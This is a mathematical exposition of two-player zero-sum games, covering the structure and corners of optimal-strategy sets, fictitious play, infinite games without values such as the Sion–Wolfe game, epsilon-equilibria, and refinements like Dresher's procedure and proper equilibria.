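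For matching pennies with Hide, C is a column of two 0s, so k = 0. In the game with the square, C is the whole matrix. Its rows are all multiples of R2, so k = 1.

Deleting every strategy that no optimal strategy uses can enlarge the set of optimal strategies. In matching pennies with Hide, no optimal strategy for Player 2 uses Heads or Tails. If we delete both columns, only Hide is left, and Player 1 can optimally play heads with any probability from 0 to 1 instead of only from ¼ to ¾. This contradicts the claim in *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) that such deletions leave the equilibria essentially unchanged. Shapley and colleagues prove that the old optimal set lies inside the new one and has the same dimension.

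They also prove a converse. Given two polytopes of mixed strategies that satisfy the dimension relation, we can construct a game with exactly these optimal sets if we can add enough strategies that neither player ever uses. These extra strategies set the boundaries of the polytopes. In matching pennies with Hide, the Heads column bounds Player 1's segment at ¾ and the Tails column bounds it at ¼. The game with the square needs no extra strategies, because its segments end where a probability reaches 0.

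### How to find the corners

A polytope is determined by its corners, since every other point is a mixture of them. In 1950, Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow showed that every pair of corners, one from A and one from B, comes from a square submatrix of the payoff matrix. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games*, state the result in terms of cofactors. The cofactor of an entry is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting the entry's row and column, with its sign reversed if the row and column numbers add up to an odd number. The only entry of a 1×1 matrix has cofactor 1.

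Let S be the sum of all the cofactors of the submatrix, and suppose S isn't zero. The probability of each row is the sum of the cofactors in that row divided by S, and the probability of each column is the sum of the cofactors in that column divided by S. Rows and columns outside the submatrix get probability 0. If the resulting strategies are optimal, they are a pair of corners, and the value of the game is the determinant of the submatrix divided by S. Every pair of corners comes from some submatrix in this way.

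Raghavan's card game shows how this works. Take the three guessing plans "1, then 3, then 2", "2 first" and "3, then 1, then 2". Their columns form a 3×3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 2), (3, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 1) and determinant 9. These are its cofactors:

| Cofactors | 1, 3, 2 | 2 first | 3, 1, 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card 1** | −5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Card 2** | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Card 3** | 4 | 3 | −5 | 2 |
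| **Column sum** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Dividing the row and column sums by 5 gives the optimal strategies we already know, and dividing the determinant by 5 gives the value, 9/5. Player 1 earns 2, which is more than 9/5, against each of the two plans we left out, so Player 2 has no reason to use them.

This check is necessary. In matching pennies with Hide, the submatrix of the Heads and Tails columns gives a payoff of 0, with both players mixing equally between Heads and Tails. That isn't an equilibrium, because Player 2 can lower the payoff to −½ by playing Hide. The Heads and Hide columns give p = ¾ and the Tails and Hide columns give p = ¼, which are the two ends of Player 1's segment.

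The formulas use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so if all payoffs are rational numbers, the value and the corners are rational too. The number of submatrices to try is finite but grows quickly with the size of the game. There are 9 in matching pennies with Hide, 55 in the card game and more than 137 billion in a 20×20 game. For a game of that size, solving the linear programs is much faster.

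### Why a typical game has only one equilibrium

The card game has only one equilibrium. Any optimal strategy of Player 1 must earn exactly 9/5 against each of the three plans that Player 2 uses. That gives three equations for three probabilities, and they have only one solution because the determinant isn't zero. No optimal strategy of Player 2 uses the other two plans, so the same reasoning shows that Player 2's probabilities are also unique. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) includes the general test for square matrices. If the matrix is invertible and the Shapley–Snow formulas for the whole matrix give only positive probabilities, each player has only one optimal strategy.

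Each player normally has only one optimal strategy. Suppose that the optimal strategies use r rows and c columns. Player 1's r probabilities and the value are r + 1 unknowns, which must satisfy c + 1 equations, one for each used column and one for the total probability. If c is larger than r, there are more equations than unknowns, so a solution exists only if the payoffs happen to make the equations consistent. The same is true of Player 2's equations if r is larger than c. Without such a coincidence, r = c, and each player has as many equations as unknowns, which normally leaves one solution.

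Shapley and colleagues proved that the matrices with a unique equilibrium form an open and dense set. If a game has several equilibria, we can make the equilibrium unique by changing the payoffs as little as we like. Once it is unique, it stays unique under all sufficiently small changes. If we draw the entries independently from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability 1.

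However, payoffs in actual games are often whole numbers, which makes coincidences common. In matching pennies with Hide, for example, hiding the coin earns Player 2 the same amount whichever side Player 1 shows.

### Equilibrium sets of full dimension

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games in which Player 1's optimal set has positive measure, meaning that it has the same dimension as the set of all Player 1's mixed strategies. Any game with value v can easily be turned into such a game by adding a column whose entries all equal some smaller number v′. Player 1 can't earn more than v′ against this column. The old optimal strategies earn at least v against every original column, and any strategy close enough to them still earns more than v′ against those columns, so the old optimal strategies and those near them are all optimal in the new game.

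Matching pennies with Hide is Moon's first example with every payoff doubled and then reduced by 1. Another example has three rows and four columns. One column pays ⅛ in every row, and each of the other three pays 1 in a different row and 0 elsewhere. A strategy is optimal if it gives every row a probability of at least ⅛, so the optimal set is a triangle with corners (¾, ⅛, ⅛), (⅛, ¾, ⅛) and (⅛, ⅛, ¾).

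If A has full dimension, there must be a constant column. In this case r = m and dim A = m − 1, so the difference in the dimension relation is 1 and the rank k is 0. Every entry of C is therefore 0, which means that every column Player 2 uses has payoff v in every row.

In these games, a learning method called fictitious play may never settle on one strategy. Each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies approach the equilibrium set in every matrix game. But Moon proves that if A has positive measure and every strategy in it uses all the rows, Player 1's frequencies don't converge to any point, however the players break ties. Moon's theorem also assumes that neither player has a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that some other strategy beats against every choice of the opponent, and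 that Player 1's starting frequencies aren't already in A.

In matching pennies with Hide, Player 2's best reply is to hide the coin while Player 1's share of heads is strictly between ¼ and ¾. Hiding gives Player 1 the same payoff from heads and tails, so it doesn't change which side has done better for Player 1 so far. Player 1 therefore keeps choosing the same side until that side's share passes ¾. Player 2 then starts matching that side, and eventually the other side has done better for Player 1. In Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds, the share of heads kept swinging between about ¼ and ¾. Players who waited for their own frequencies to settle before concluding that they had learned an equilibrium strategy would never reach that conclusion.

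### Small changes in the payoffs

If every entry of the payoff matrix changes by at most δ, the value of the game also changes by at most δ. This is because an expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it changes by at most δ. The payoff that each mixed strategy guarantees then changes by at most δ, and so does the best guarantee, which is the value. The bound can't be improved, since raising every entry by δ raises the value by exactly δ.

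The set of equilibria is less stable. Shapley and colleagues prove that every optimal strategy of a slightly changed game is close to some optimal strategy of the original. But the original may have optimal strategies with no counterpart nearby, so the set can shrink suddenly even though it can't suddenly grow. The game with the square shows how abrupt this can be. Let ε be a small positive number, and change four of the zeros:

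| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0 | ε | ε |
| **R2** | −ε | 1 | −1 |
| **R3** | −ε | −1 | 1 |

Player 1 now earns −ε(x₂ + x₃) against C1 and can guarantee the value, still 0, only by playing R1. Player 2 must likewise play C1, so the square of equilibria shrinks to its pure corner. If we reverse the sign of each ε, the square shrinks to the opposite corner, where both players choose between their other two strategies with equal probability. The value is 0 in all three games, although the last two have completely different optimal strategies.

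In matching pennies with Hide, a small change to one payoff can leave Player 1 with only one optimal strategy. If Player 1's payoff for showing tails against Hide is −0.49 instead of −0.50, the only optimal probability of heads is about 0.254. If it is −0.51, the only optimal probability is about 0.751. The value stays within 0.01 of −½ in both cases. A player who slightly misestimates the payoffs will therefore get the value nearly right, but may find only one corner of a large set of equilibria.

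### When a mediator recommends the strategies

So far the two players have randomized independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of pure strategies from a known joint distribution and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player can gain by disobeying. The payoff is still the value v, as Seven (2026) proves in *Correlated optimin*. Player 1 could ignore the mediator and play an optimal strategy, so obeying must earn Player 1 at least v. By the same reasoning, Player 2 loses at most v. The correlated equilibria also form a polytope, but it is no longer a product of one set for each player. In M, a mediator can toss a coin and recommend either (R1,C2) or (R3,C4), and no pair of independent mixed strategies produces that distribution. Each player's overall frequencies still form an optimal strategy. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash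 Equilibrium* (2023) shows this even when players can only choose between always obeying the mediator and always ignoring it. But optimal frequencies don't guarantee that a distribution is an equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, a mediator could recommend heads to both players or tails to both, with equal probability. Each player's frequencies would be optimal, but Player 1 would lose every round by obeying. The polytope of correlated equilibria can also have far more corners than the set of Nash equilibria. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2018), in *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria*, describe antagonistic games with 2n strategies per player in which the Nash set has n⁴ corners, while the number of corners of the correlated set grows factorially with n.

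## Infinite strategy sets and approximate saddle points

In a matrix game, both players always have optimal mixed strategies. With infinitely many pure strategies they may not, and some games have no value even when the players mix.

### A value without a saddle point

Suppose Player 1 chooses a number x with 0 ≤ x < 1 and wins x, whatever Player 2 does. Player 1 can guarantee a payoff as close to 1 as they like, but never 1 itself, so the lower and upper values are both 1. The game has no saddle point because, for every x, Player 1 could win more by choosing a slightly larger number.

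Mixing doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Every strategy of Player 2 is optimal here, so one player's lack of an optimal strategy is enough to rule out a saddle point. If we let Player 1 choose 1 as well, the game has a saddle point.

### A gap that mixing closes

In pure strategies, the squared distance K(x,y) = (x − y)² on the interval from 0 to 1 has lower value 0 and upper value ¼. But if Player 1 tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1, the expected payoff is

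½y² + ½(1 − y)² = ¼ + (y − ½)²,

which is at least ¼ for every y. Player 2 can already hold the payoff to ¼ by choosing ½, so the value in mixed strategies is ¼.

This equilibrium is the only one. By the formula, the expected payoff against the coin toss exceeds ¼ unless y is ½. If Player 1 uses any other distribution, Player 2 can choose the mean of that distribution, which makes the expected payoff equal to its variance. That variance is less than ¼, because the fair toss between the endpoints is the only distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with a variance as large as ¼.

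### Naming the larger integer

Now let each player name a positive integer. The player with the larger integer wins, and Player 1 wins ties. The payoff is 1 if Player 1 wins and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff equals Player 1's chance of winning.

The probabilities in any mixed strategy of Player 1 add up to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is an integer t such that Player 1 names t or more with probability less than ε. If Player 2 names t, Player 1 wins with probability less than ε. The lower value is therefore 0 and, by the same argument with the roles exchanged, the upper value is 1. Allowing mixed strategies leaves the gap between the two values as large as it was with pure strategies.

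In a win-lose game, every play ends with one player winning and the other losing. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, proves that such a game and all its restrictions to smaller strategy sets have values in mixed strategies exactly when none of these games is a relabeled copy of the larger-integer game.

The trouble can arise even when the numbers are bounded. In 1938, Jean Ville gave an example in which the players try to outbid each other with numbers between 0 and 1, but the highest bid, 1, is a bad choice. Each player therefore wants to bid just below 1 and closer to it than the other.

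### The Sion–Wolfe game

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a less extreme example in 1957. Both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and K(x,y) is

- 1 if y < x or y > x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½,
- −1 if x < y < x + ½.

We can read this as a fight over two battlefields. Player 1 sends x units of troops to the first and 1 − x to the second. Player 2 sends y and 1 − y, and already has half a unit at the second. Player 1 receives 1, plus 1 for each battlefield they win and minus 1 for each one they lose.

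The lower value of the Sion–Wolfe game is 1/3 and the upper value is 3/7. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) lists strategies that attain them. Player 1 guarantees at least 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 2 keeps the payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

To see why Player 1 can't guarantee more than 1/3, let a be the probability that Player 1 chooses a number below ½. If Player 2 replies with 1, Player 1 wins only with those numbers, so the payoff is at most a. If Player 2 replies with a number just below ½, Player 2 beats nearly all of Player 1's numbers below ½ and loses to the rest, so the payoff is close to 1 − 2a. At least one of a and 1 − 2a is at most 1/3.

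Player 2 can't do better than 3/7 because Player 1 can reply with 0, a number just below ½, or 1. The table shows the payoffs for these three replies, and its last row gives their average with weights 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

| | y = 0 | 0 < y < ½ | y = ½ | ½ < y < 1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x just below ½** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **x = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
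| **Weighted average** | 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

The average is never below 3/7, so against any mixed strategy of Player 2, at least one of the replies earns 3/7 or as close to it as Player 1 likes. The middle row holds for a given y only if x is close enough to ½, and how close depends on Player 2's strategy. Both arguments require one player to see the other's distribution and then move closer to ½ than the other did, which the two players can't both do.

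Restricting the players to a fine grid does not give a single estimate of the game's "real" value. Aspect and Ewerhart let both players choose only from the numbers 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The value is then 2/5 for every even n from 4 upward and 3/7 for every odd n from 5 upward, so it does not converge as n grows. For even n, the value is 1/3 if only Player 1 has to stay on the grid and 3/7 if only Player 2 does.

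The game's lack of a value also depends on the exact number ½ in the payoff rule. If we replace ½ with any α between ½ and 1, the game has value 1/3. For α between 1/3 and ½, the value is ½, which is above the upper value of the original game.

### What Sion's theorem requires

A year after the joint paper, Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gave conditions that rule out a gap.

**Theorem.** Let X and Y be convex sets, at least one of them compact. Suppose that K is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x for each fixed y, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y for each fixed x. Then the lower and upper values are equal.

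In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. K is quasi-concave in x if, for every number c, the strategies x that earn at least c form a convex set. On an interval, this means the payoff never falls and then rises again. Upper semicontinuity in x means that if a sequence of strategies approaches x, the limit of their payoffs is never above the payoff at x, so Player 1's payoff cannot suddenly drop at x. The conditions in y are the same with the signs reversed, so Player 2's loss cannot suddenly jump up at the limit of a sequence of strategies.

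The squared distance (x − y)² satisfies every condition except quasi-concavity. Against y = ½, Player 1's good replies form two separate intervals, one near 0 and one near 1. Player 1 can't randomize between them with pure strategies, so there is a gap of ¼.

Sion gives an example in which only semicontinuity fails. Player 1 chooses a number x from 0 to 1, and Player 2 chooses a number y from the same range. Player 2 wins, with payoff 0, by choosing 0 when x is below ½ or 1 when x is at least ½. In all other cases the payoff is 1. Either player can win if they know the other's choice, so the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. Semicontinuity fails only at x = ½ against y = 1, where Player 1 loses despite winning with every x below ½. Mixing closes this gap too, because each player can secure ½ by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

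If one strategy set is compact, the values are equal, but the other player may still have no optimal strategy, as in the game with payoff x, where x < 1. If both sets are compact, there is a saddle point. The guarantee g(x) is an infimum of upper semicontinuous functions, so it is upper semicontinuous and has a maximum on a compact set. Likewise, Player 2's cap h(y) has a minimum, so both players attain the value. If neither set is compact, the game may have no value, as in the larger-integer game. That game lacks only compactness, since its sets of mixed strategies are convex and the expected payoff is linear and continuous in each player's probabilities.

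The convexity conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Wu (1959) replaced them with conditions about connected sets, which can hold even when each player chooses a point on a circle.

### Glicksberg's theorem and mixed strategies

Mixing makes the expected payoff linear in each player's strategy, and therefore both quasi-concave and quasi-convex. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, ensures the remaining requirements, compactness and continuity, by placing conditions on the original game.

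**Theorem.** If both sets of pure strategies are compact and K is continuous, the game has a value in mixed strategies and both players have optimal strategies.

Glicksberg proved this result with a fixed-point argument that also gives Nash equilibria in games that have more players or are not antagonistic. For antagonistic games, we can also derive it from Sion's theorem. We say that a sequence of distributions converges if the average of every continuous function under them converges. With this definition, the distributions over a compact set of pure strategies also form a compact set, and the expected payoff is continuous when K is continuous.

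In the larger-integer game, compactness fails because the probability can move to ever larger integers, so that the probability of each fixed integer tends to zero. In the Sion–Wolfe game the sets are compact, but K isn't continuous. For even n, each player's only optimal strategy on the grid gives probability 1/5 to the last point before ½. As the grid becomes finer, this probability moves to ½, where the payoffs are different. Player 1's limiting strategy chooses 0, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and guarantees only 1/5.

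K need not be continuous for the game to have a value. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, proves that a value exists if the pure strategy sets are compact and K is upper semicontinuous in x, lower semicontinuous in y, and bounded from above or from below. Each player can then get within any ε > 0 of the value by mixing finitely many pure strategies. The Sion–Wolfe game violates both semicontinuity conditions. Player 1 wins 1 against y = 1 by playing just below ½ but 0 by playing ½, and the same is true of Player 2 against x = 0.

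The RAND memorandum *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs* gives another theorem, which requires only one kind of semicontinuity, but in both variables together. The Sion–Wolfe game meets this condition if we change the payoff for the ties y = x and y = x + ½ to 1 or −1. If ties pay 1, Player 1 wins every time by choosing 1, and the value is 1. If they pay −1, the value is 0. Player 1 secures it by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Player 2 by choosing ½ or 1 with equal probability. The game lacks a value only when ties pay something strictly between −1 and 1, as they do in the original.

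Whether a game has a value can also depend on which mixed strategies we allow. In Harold Kuhn's example, reported by Mertens, Player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1, and Player 2 picks a continuous function φ from that interval to itself with average ½. The payoff is φ(x). Player 1 can guarantee ½ by drawing x uniformly, and Player 2 can hold the payoff to ½ by choosing the constant function ½. But if Player 1 may mix only finitely many numbers, Player 2 can choose a function that is zero at all of them, so Player 1 can guarantee only 0. This doesn't contradict Mertens's theorem, because Player 2's strategy set isn't compact.

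Yanovskaya (1970), in *The solution of the infinite zero-sum two-person games infinite-additive strategies*, proved that every game with bounded payoffs has a value if we also allow finitely additive strategies. Such a strategy can give every single integer probability 0 and the set of all integers probability 1, as if the player had named an infinitely large integer. If both players use such strategies, the expected payoff can depend on whose choice we average over first, so the theory needs an extra rule to define it. Whitmeyer (2026), in *TANSTAAFE*, constructs a game in which a finitely additive equilibrium gives probability 0 to each strictly dominated strategy but probability 1 to the set of all of them.

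### Nearly optimal strategies combine freely

If a game has a value v, each player can guarantee it to within any ε > 0, even without an optimal strategy. Call x ε-optimal if g(x) ≥ v − ε, and y ε-optimal if h(y) ≤ v + ε. If both are ε-optimal, then

v − ε ≤ g(x) ≤ K(x,y) ≤ h(y) ≤ v + ε,

so the payoff is within ε of the value, however the players found their strategies.

We can also bound what they could gain by switching. With y fixed, Player 1 can raise the payoff to at most h(y), a gain of h(y) − K(x,y). With x fixed, Player 2 can lower it to at best g(x), a gain of K(x,y) − g(x). The payoff cancels when we add the two:

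total possible gain = h(y) − g(x) ≤ 2ε.

For instance, let K(x,y) = x − y, where both players choose numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The value is 0, and neither player has an optimal strategy. The ε-optimal strategies are the numbers from 1 − ε upward, and if both players use one, neither can gain more than ε by switching alone.

It can also happen that one player can gain the full 2ε by changing strategy, while the other can gain nothing. In the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the value is 0, and the first row and first column are both 1-optimal. If the players use them, Player 1 can gain 2 by switching to the second row, but Player 2 can't gain by switching columns.

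The pairs of ε-optimal strategies form a rectangle, which shrinks as ε decreases. The pairs that remain for every ε > 0 are exactly the saddle points. In the game with payoff x − y, every rectangle is nonempty, but no pair belongs to all of them.

### Approximate equilibria can lose accuracy when swapped

An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. This condition applies to the pair rather than to what each strategy guarantees, and swapping strategies between two ε-equilibria can raise the error from ε to 4ε.

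Let (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂) be ε-equilibria. The first half of the chain that we used for exact saddle points still works, with an error of ε at each step:

K(x₁,y₁) ≤ K(x₁,y₂) + ε ≤ K(x₂,y₂) + 2ε.

We can exchange the two pairs in this argument, so their payoffs differ by at most 2ε.

Now consider the swapped pair (x₁,y₂). Because Player 1 can gain at most ε at (x₂,y₂), h(y₂) ≤ K(x₂,y₂) + ε. Because Player 2 can gain at most ε at (x₁,y₁), g(x₁) ≥ K(x₁,y₁) − ε. The total possible gain at the swapped pair is therefore

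h(y₂) − g(x₁) ≤ K(x₂,y₂) − K(x₁,y₁) + 2ε ≤ 4ε.

A 3×2 matrix reaches both bounds with ε = 1:

| | C1 | C2 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| **R2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **R3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Column maximum** | 0 | 2 | |

At (R1,C1), Player 1 can gain 1 by moving to R2 or R3, and Player 2 can gain 1 by moving to C2. At (R2,C2), Player 1 can gain 1 by moving to R3, and Player 2 can gain 1 by moving to C1. Both pairs are 1-equilibria, and their payoffs, −1 and 1, differ by 2. But if Player 1 plays R1 from the first pair and Player 2 plays C2 from the second, the payoff is −2, and Player 1 can gain 4 by moving to R3. Multiplying every entry by any ε > 0 gives the corresponding example for ε-equilibria.

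The value of this game is 0, but R1 guarantees only −2 and C2 caps the payoff only at 2. The payoff at (R1,C1) is higher than R1's guarantee because C1 isn't Player 2's best reply to R1. In general, a strategy from an ε-equilibrium of a game with a value is 2ε-optimal, and it may be no better than that.

The other swapped pair, (R2,C1), is an exact saddle point. The total possible gain at a pair is h(y) − g(x), where h depends only on y and g only on x, so swapping strategies between two pairs leaves the sum of their total gains unchanged. At two ε-equilibria this sum is at most 4ε, so if one swapped pair has a total gain of 4ε, the other must have none.

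The same formula shows which games have approximate equilibria. The total gain h(y) − g(x) is never smaller than the gap between the upper and lower values, so an ε-equilibrium can exist only if the gap is at most 2ε. In the Sion–Wolfe game the gap is 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so there is no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21. If a game has a value, any pair of ε/2-optimal strategies forms an ε-equilibrium. An antagonistic game therefore has a value exactly when it has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Aspect and Ewerhart credit this result to S. H. Tijs.

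## What swapping does not preserve when the opponent errs

In M, Player 1 can swap R1 for R3 without losing anything against an optimal opponent or lowering the guarantee of 2. But the two rows can give Player 1 different payoffs when the opponent doesn't play optimally.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **R3** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If Player 2 wrongly plays C1, Player 1 wins 2 more with R1 than with R3. If Player 2 wrongly plays C3, Player 1 wins 1 more with R3 than with R1. Player 2's optimal columns, C2 and C4, are easier to compare. Player 2 loses 2 with either column against R1 or R3, but if Player 1 wrongly plays R2, Player 2 still loses 2 with C2 and only 1 with C4.

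Playing an optimal strategy doesn't always gain from an opponent's bad play. In matching pennies, always showing heads is bad play for Player 2, but Player 1's only optimal strategy, the fair toss, still averages 0 against it. By the equalizer theorem, Player 1 has an optimal strategy that earns more than the value against a column exactly when that column has probability zero in every optimal strategy of Player 2. Below, a "mistake" is a pure strategy that has probability zero in every optimal strategy of the player choosing it. In M, the mistakes are C1 and C3 for Player 2 and R2 for Player 1.

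### Discarding weakly dominated strategies

One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse against any opposing strategy and is better against at least one. In M, C4 weakly dominates C2, so Player 2 has no good reason to choose C2 even though it is optimal. Neither R1 nor R3 dominates the other.

A simple rule is to discard every weakly dominated strategy. This never removes all the optimal strategies, because any strategy that weakly dominates an optimal one guarantees at least as much and is therefore also optimal.

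Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, give an example from a three-card poker game with an ace, a king and a queen. They used Gambit, a game theory program, to find an optimal strategy. In that strategy, a player with the ace checks, and if the opponent then bets, the player calls instead of raising. The ace can't lose, so raising is never worse than calling, but it doesn't increase the payoff the player can guarantee, because a sensible opponent would fold. Against an opponent who would wrongly call the raise, raising would win an extra dollar.

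Repeating the rule can give different results depending on the order of deletion. If we first delete C1 and C2 from M, which C4 dominates, only columns C3 and C4 remain. R3 now weakly dominates R1, and we end up with the single pair (R3,C4). If we instead delete C1, then R2, then C3, all four pure saddle points remain and we can delete nothing more.

The payoff is 2 either way. The order can also change the payoffs in other games, but not in an antagonistic game, because if switching between two strategies doesn't change a player's own payoff, it doesn't change the opponent's either. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that this condition holds in all strictly competitive games, which include antagonistic games.

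### Dresher's procedure

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, proposed a more selective rule in his 1961 book *Games of Strategy*. Player 1 first secures the value of the game, then secures as much as possible from the opponent's mistakes:

1. Find Player 1's optimal strategies and Player 2's mistakes.
2. If all of Player 1's optimal strategies do equally well against every mistake, stop.
3. Otherwise, form a new game in which Player 1 can use only the corners of the optimal set, and mixtures of them, and Player 2 can use only the mistakes. Go back to step 1 with this game.

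In M, Player 1's optimal set has corners R1 and R3, so the new game is

| | C1 | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5 | 3 |
| **R3** | 3 | 4 |

This game has no saddle point in pure strategies. If Player 1 plays R1 with probability p and R3 otherwise, the expected payoff is 3 + 2p against C1 and 4 − p against C3. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. Player 1's optimal strategy is to play R1 with probability 1/3 and R3 with probability 2/3, which earns 11/3 on average against either mistake. Either row alone guarantees only 3. This is the only optimal strategy in the new game, so the procedure stops here.

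Player 2's choice is simpler because Player 1 can make only one mistake, R2. Against R2, Player 2 loses 1 with C4 and 2 with C2, so Player 2 should play C4.

In matching pennies with Hide, Player 1 can optimally show heads with any probability from ¼ to ¾, and Player 2 errs by playing Heads or Tails. The procedure selects the fair toss, which earns 0 against either mistake, ½ more than the value of the game. Any other optimal strategy earns less than 0 against one of the two mistakes.

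As Dresher described it, the procedure requires a list of all the corners of the optimal set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, avoid the list by carrying the conditions for optimality forward from one round to the next. To find Player 1's strategy, their version solves at most two linear programs for each of Player 2's pure strategies.

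### Perfect and proper equilibria

Two refinements of Nash equilibrium also select among optimal strategies by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose that both players use all their pure strategies with positive probability, but use any that isn't a best reply with probability at most ε. An equilibrium is *perfect*, a concept due to Reinhard Selten, if it is a limit of such strategy pairs as ε goes to zero. Eric van Damme proved that an equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect exactly when neither of its strategies is weakly dominated, even by a mixed strategy.

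Roger Myerson's *proper* equilibrium adds the assumption that players are less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff more. If one pure strategy is a worse reply than another, its probability must be at most a small fraction ε of the other's, even when neither is a best reply.

Van Damme proved that if both players use Dresher's procedure, the resulting pair of strategies is a proper equilibrium. In M, this pair is the only proper equilibrium. If Player 1 always played R1, Player 2 would lose more by playing C1 than C3 (5 instead of 3), so nearly all of Player 2's mistakes would be C3. But R3 is the better row against C3. If Player 1 always played R3, nearly all the mistakes would be C1, and R1 would be better. So always playing one of these rows can't be part of a proper equilibrium. When Player 1 plays R1 and R3 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, Player 2 loses the same amount from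 either mistake.

The equilibria of M form a square. The perfect equilibria are the edge on which Player 2 always plays C4, and the proper equilibrium is a single point on that edge.

Strategies from different perfect equilibria of an antagonistic game can still be swapped, because whether a strategy is weakly dominated doesn't depend on which strategy the opponent chooses. Strategies from different proper equilibria can be swapped too. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) report in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* that van Damme showed the proper equilibria form a product of two polytopes.

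### Handing back a gift

In games with several moves, an optimal strategy may call for a bad move after the opponent has made a mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen give a small example. Player 2 can stop the game at a payoff of 0 or let Player 1 move. Player 1 then chooses between U, with a payoff of 0, and D, with a payoff of 1.

| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 |

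The value is 0, and both (U, Stop) and (D, Stop) are saddle points. If Player 2 mistakenly continues, a Player 1 who planned to play U gains nothing from the mistake. An optimal strategy can forgo the whole gain from an opponent's mistake, but it can't leave Player 1 with less than the value. If U gave Player 1 −1 after Player 2 continued, Player 2 would gain by continuing, and U would no longer be optimal.

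Backward induction prevents this error because it chooses the best move at every position, including those that good play never reaches. If some moves are hidden, the later part of the game may not be solvable separately. In Miltersen and Sørensen's game Guess-the-Ace, one player may offer the other $1,000 for correctly saying whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. The first player can only lose money by making the offer, so should never make it. Any answer is therefore part of some equilibrium, and Gambit found one in which the second player says "ace of spades". If the first player makes the offer anyway, that answer wins about $19 on average, while saying the card is not the ace of spades wins about $981.

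Discarding weakly dominated strategies rules out that answer, but not every strange strategy. Suppose Player 2 hides a penny heads or tails up, and Player 1 wins it by guessing correctly. Before the guess, Player 2 may also give Player 1 a second penny as a gift. Gambit returned a strategy in which Player 1 guesses at random if there is no gift but always guesses heads after receiving one. If Player 2 hides the penny tails up and gives the gift, Player 1 gets only the gift, when a random guess would have guaranteed an average of 1½ pennies. The only proper equilibrium has Player 1 guess at random in both cases, since a Player 2 who foolishly gave away a penny may still be clever enough to exploit a predictable guess.

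Even with perfect information, it can be right to randomize between moves that give the opponent different chances to err. In another of their examples, Player 1 chooses U or D, and Player 2 then chooses Player 1's payoff, either 0 or 1 after U and either 0 or 2 after D. Player 1 gains twice as much from a mistake after D, but in the proper equilibrium chooses U with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3, because if Player 1 always chose D, Player 2 could concentrate on avoiding mistakes there. Miltersen and Sørensen also applied their method to tic-tac-toe and found that proper play opens in the middle square with probability only 1/13.

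### Playing safe or exploiting a weak opponent

Dresher's procedure and the refinements select only among optimal strategies. Whether a player should ever give up the guarantee in order to win more from a weak opponent is more controversial. J. D. Williams wrote in his textbook that players should use the strategies given by a game's solution. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa were more cautious, saying that Player 1 can learn from the theory what can be guaranteed, but not what to do.

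Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, sides with the critics of playing safe, arguing that it is irrational to give up certain gains if we know that the opponent will choose badly. In a 2×2 game without a saddle point, a player's optimal mixed strategy earns the same amount whatever the opponent does, so it gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies, for example, Player 1 could win 1 every time by showing tails if Player 2 always shows heads.

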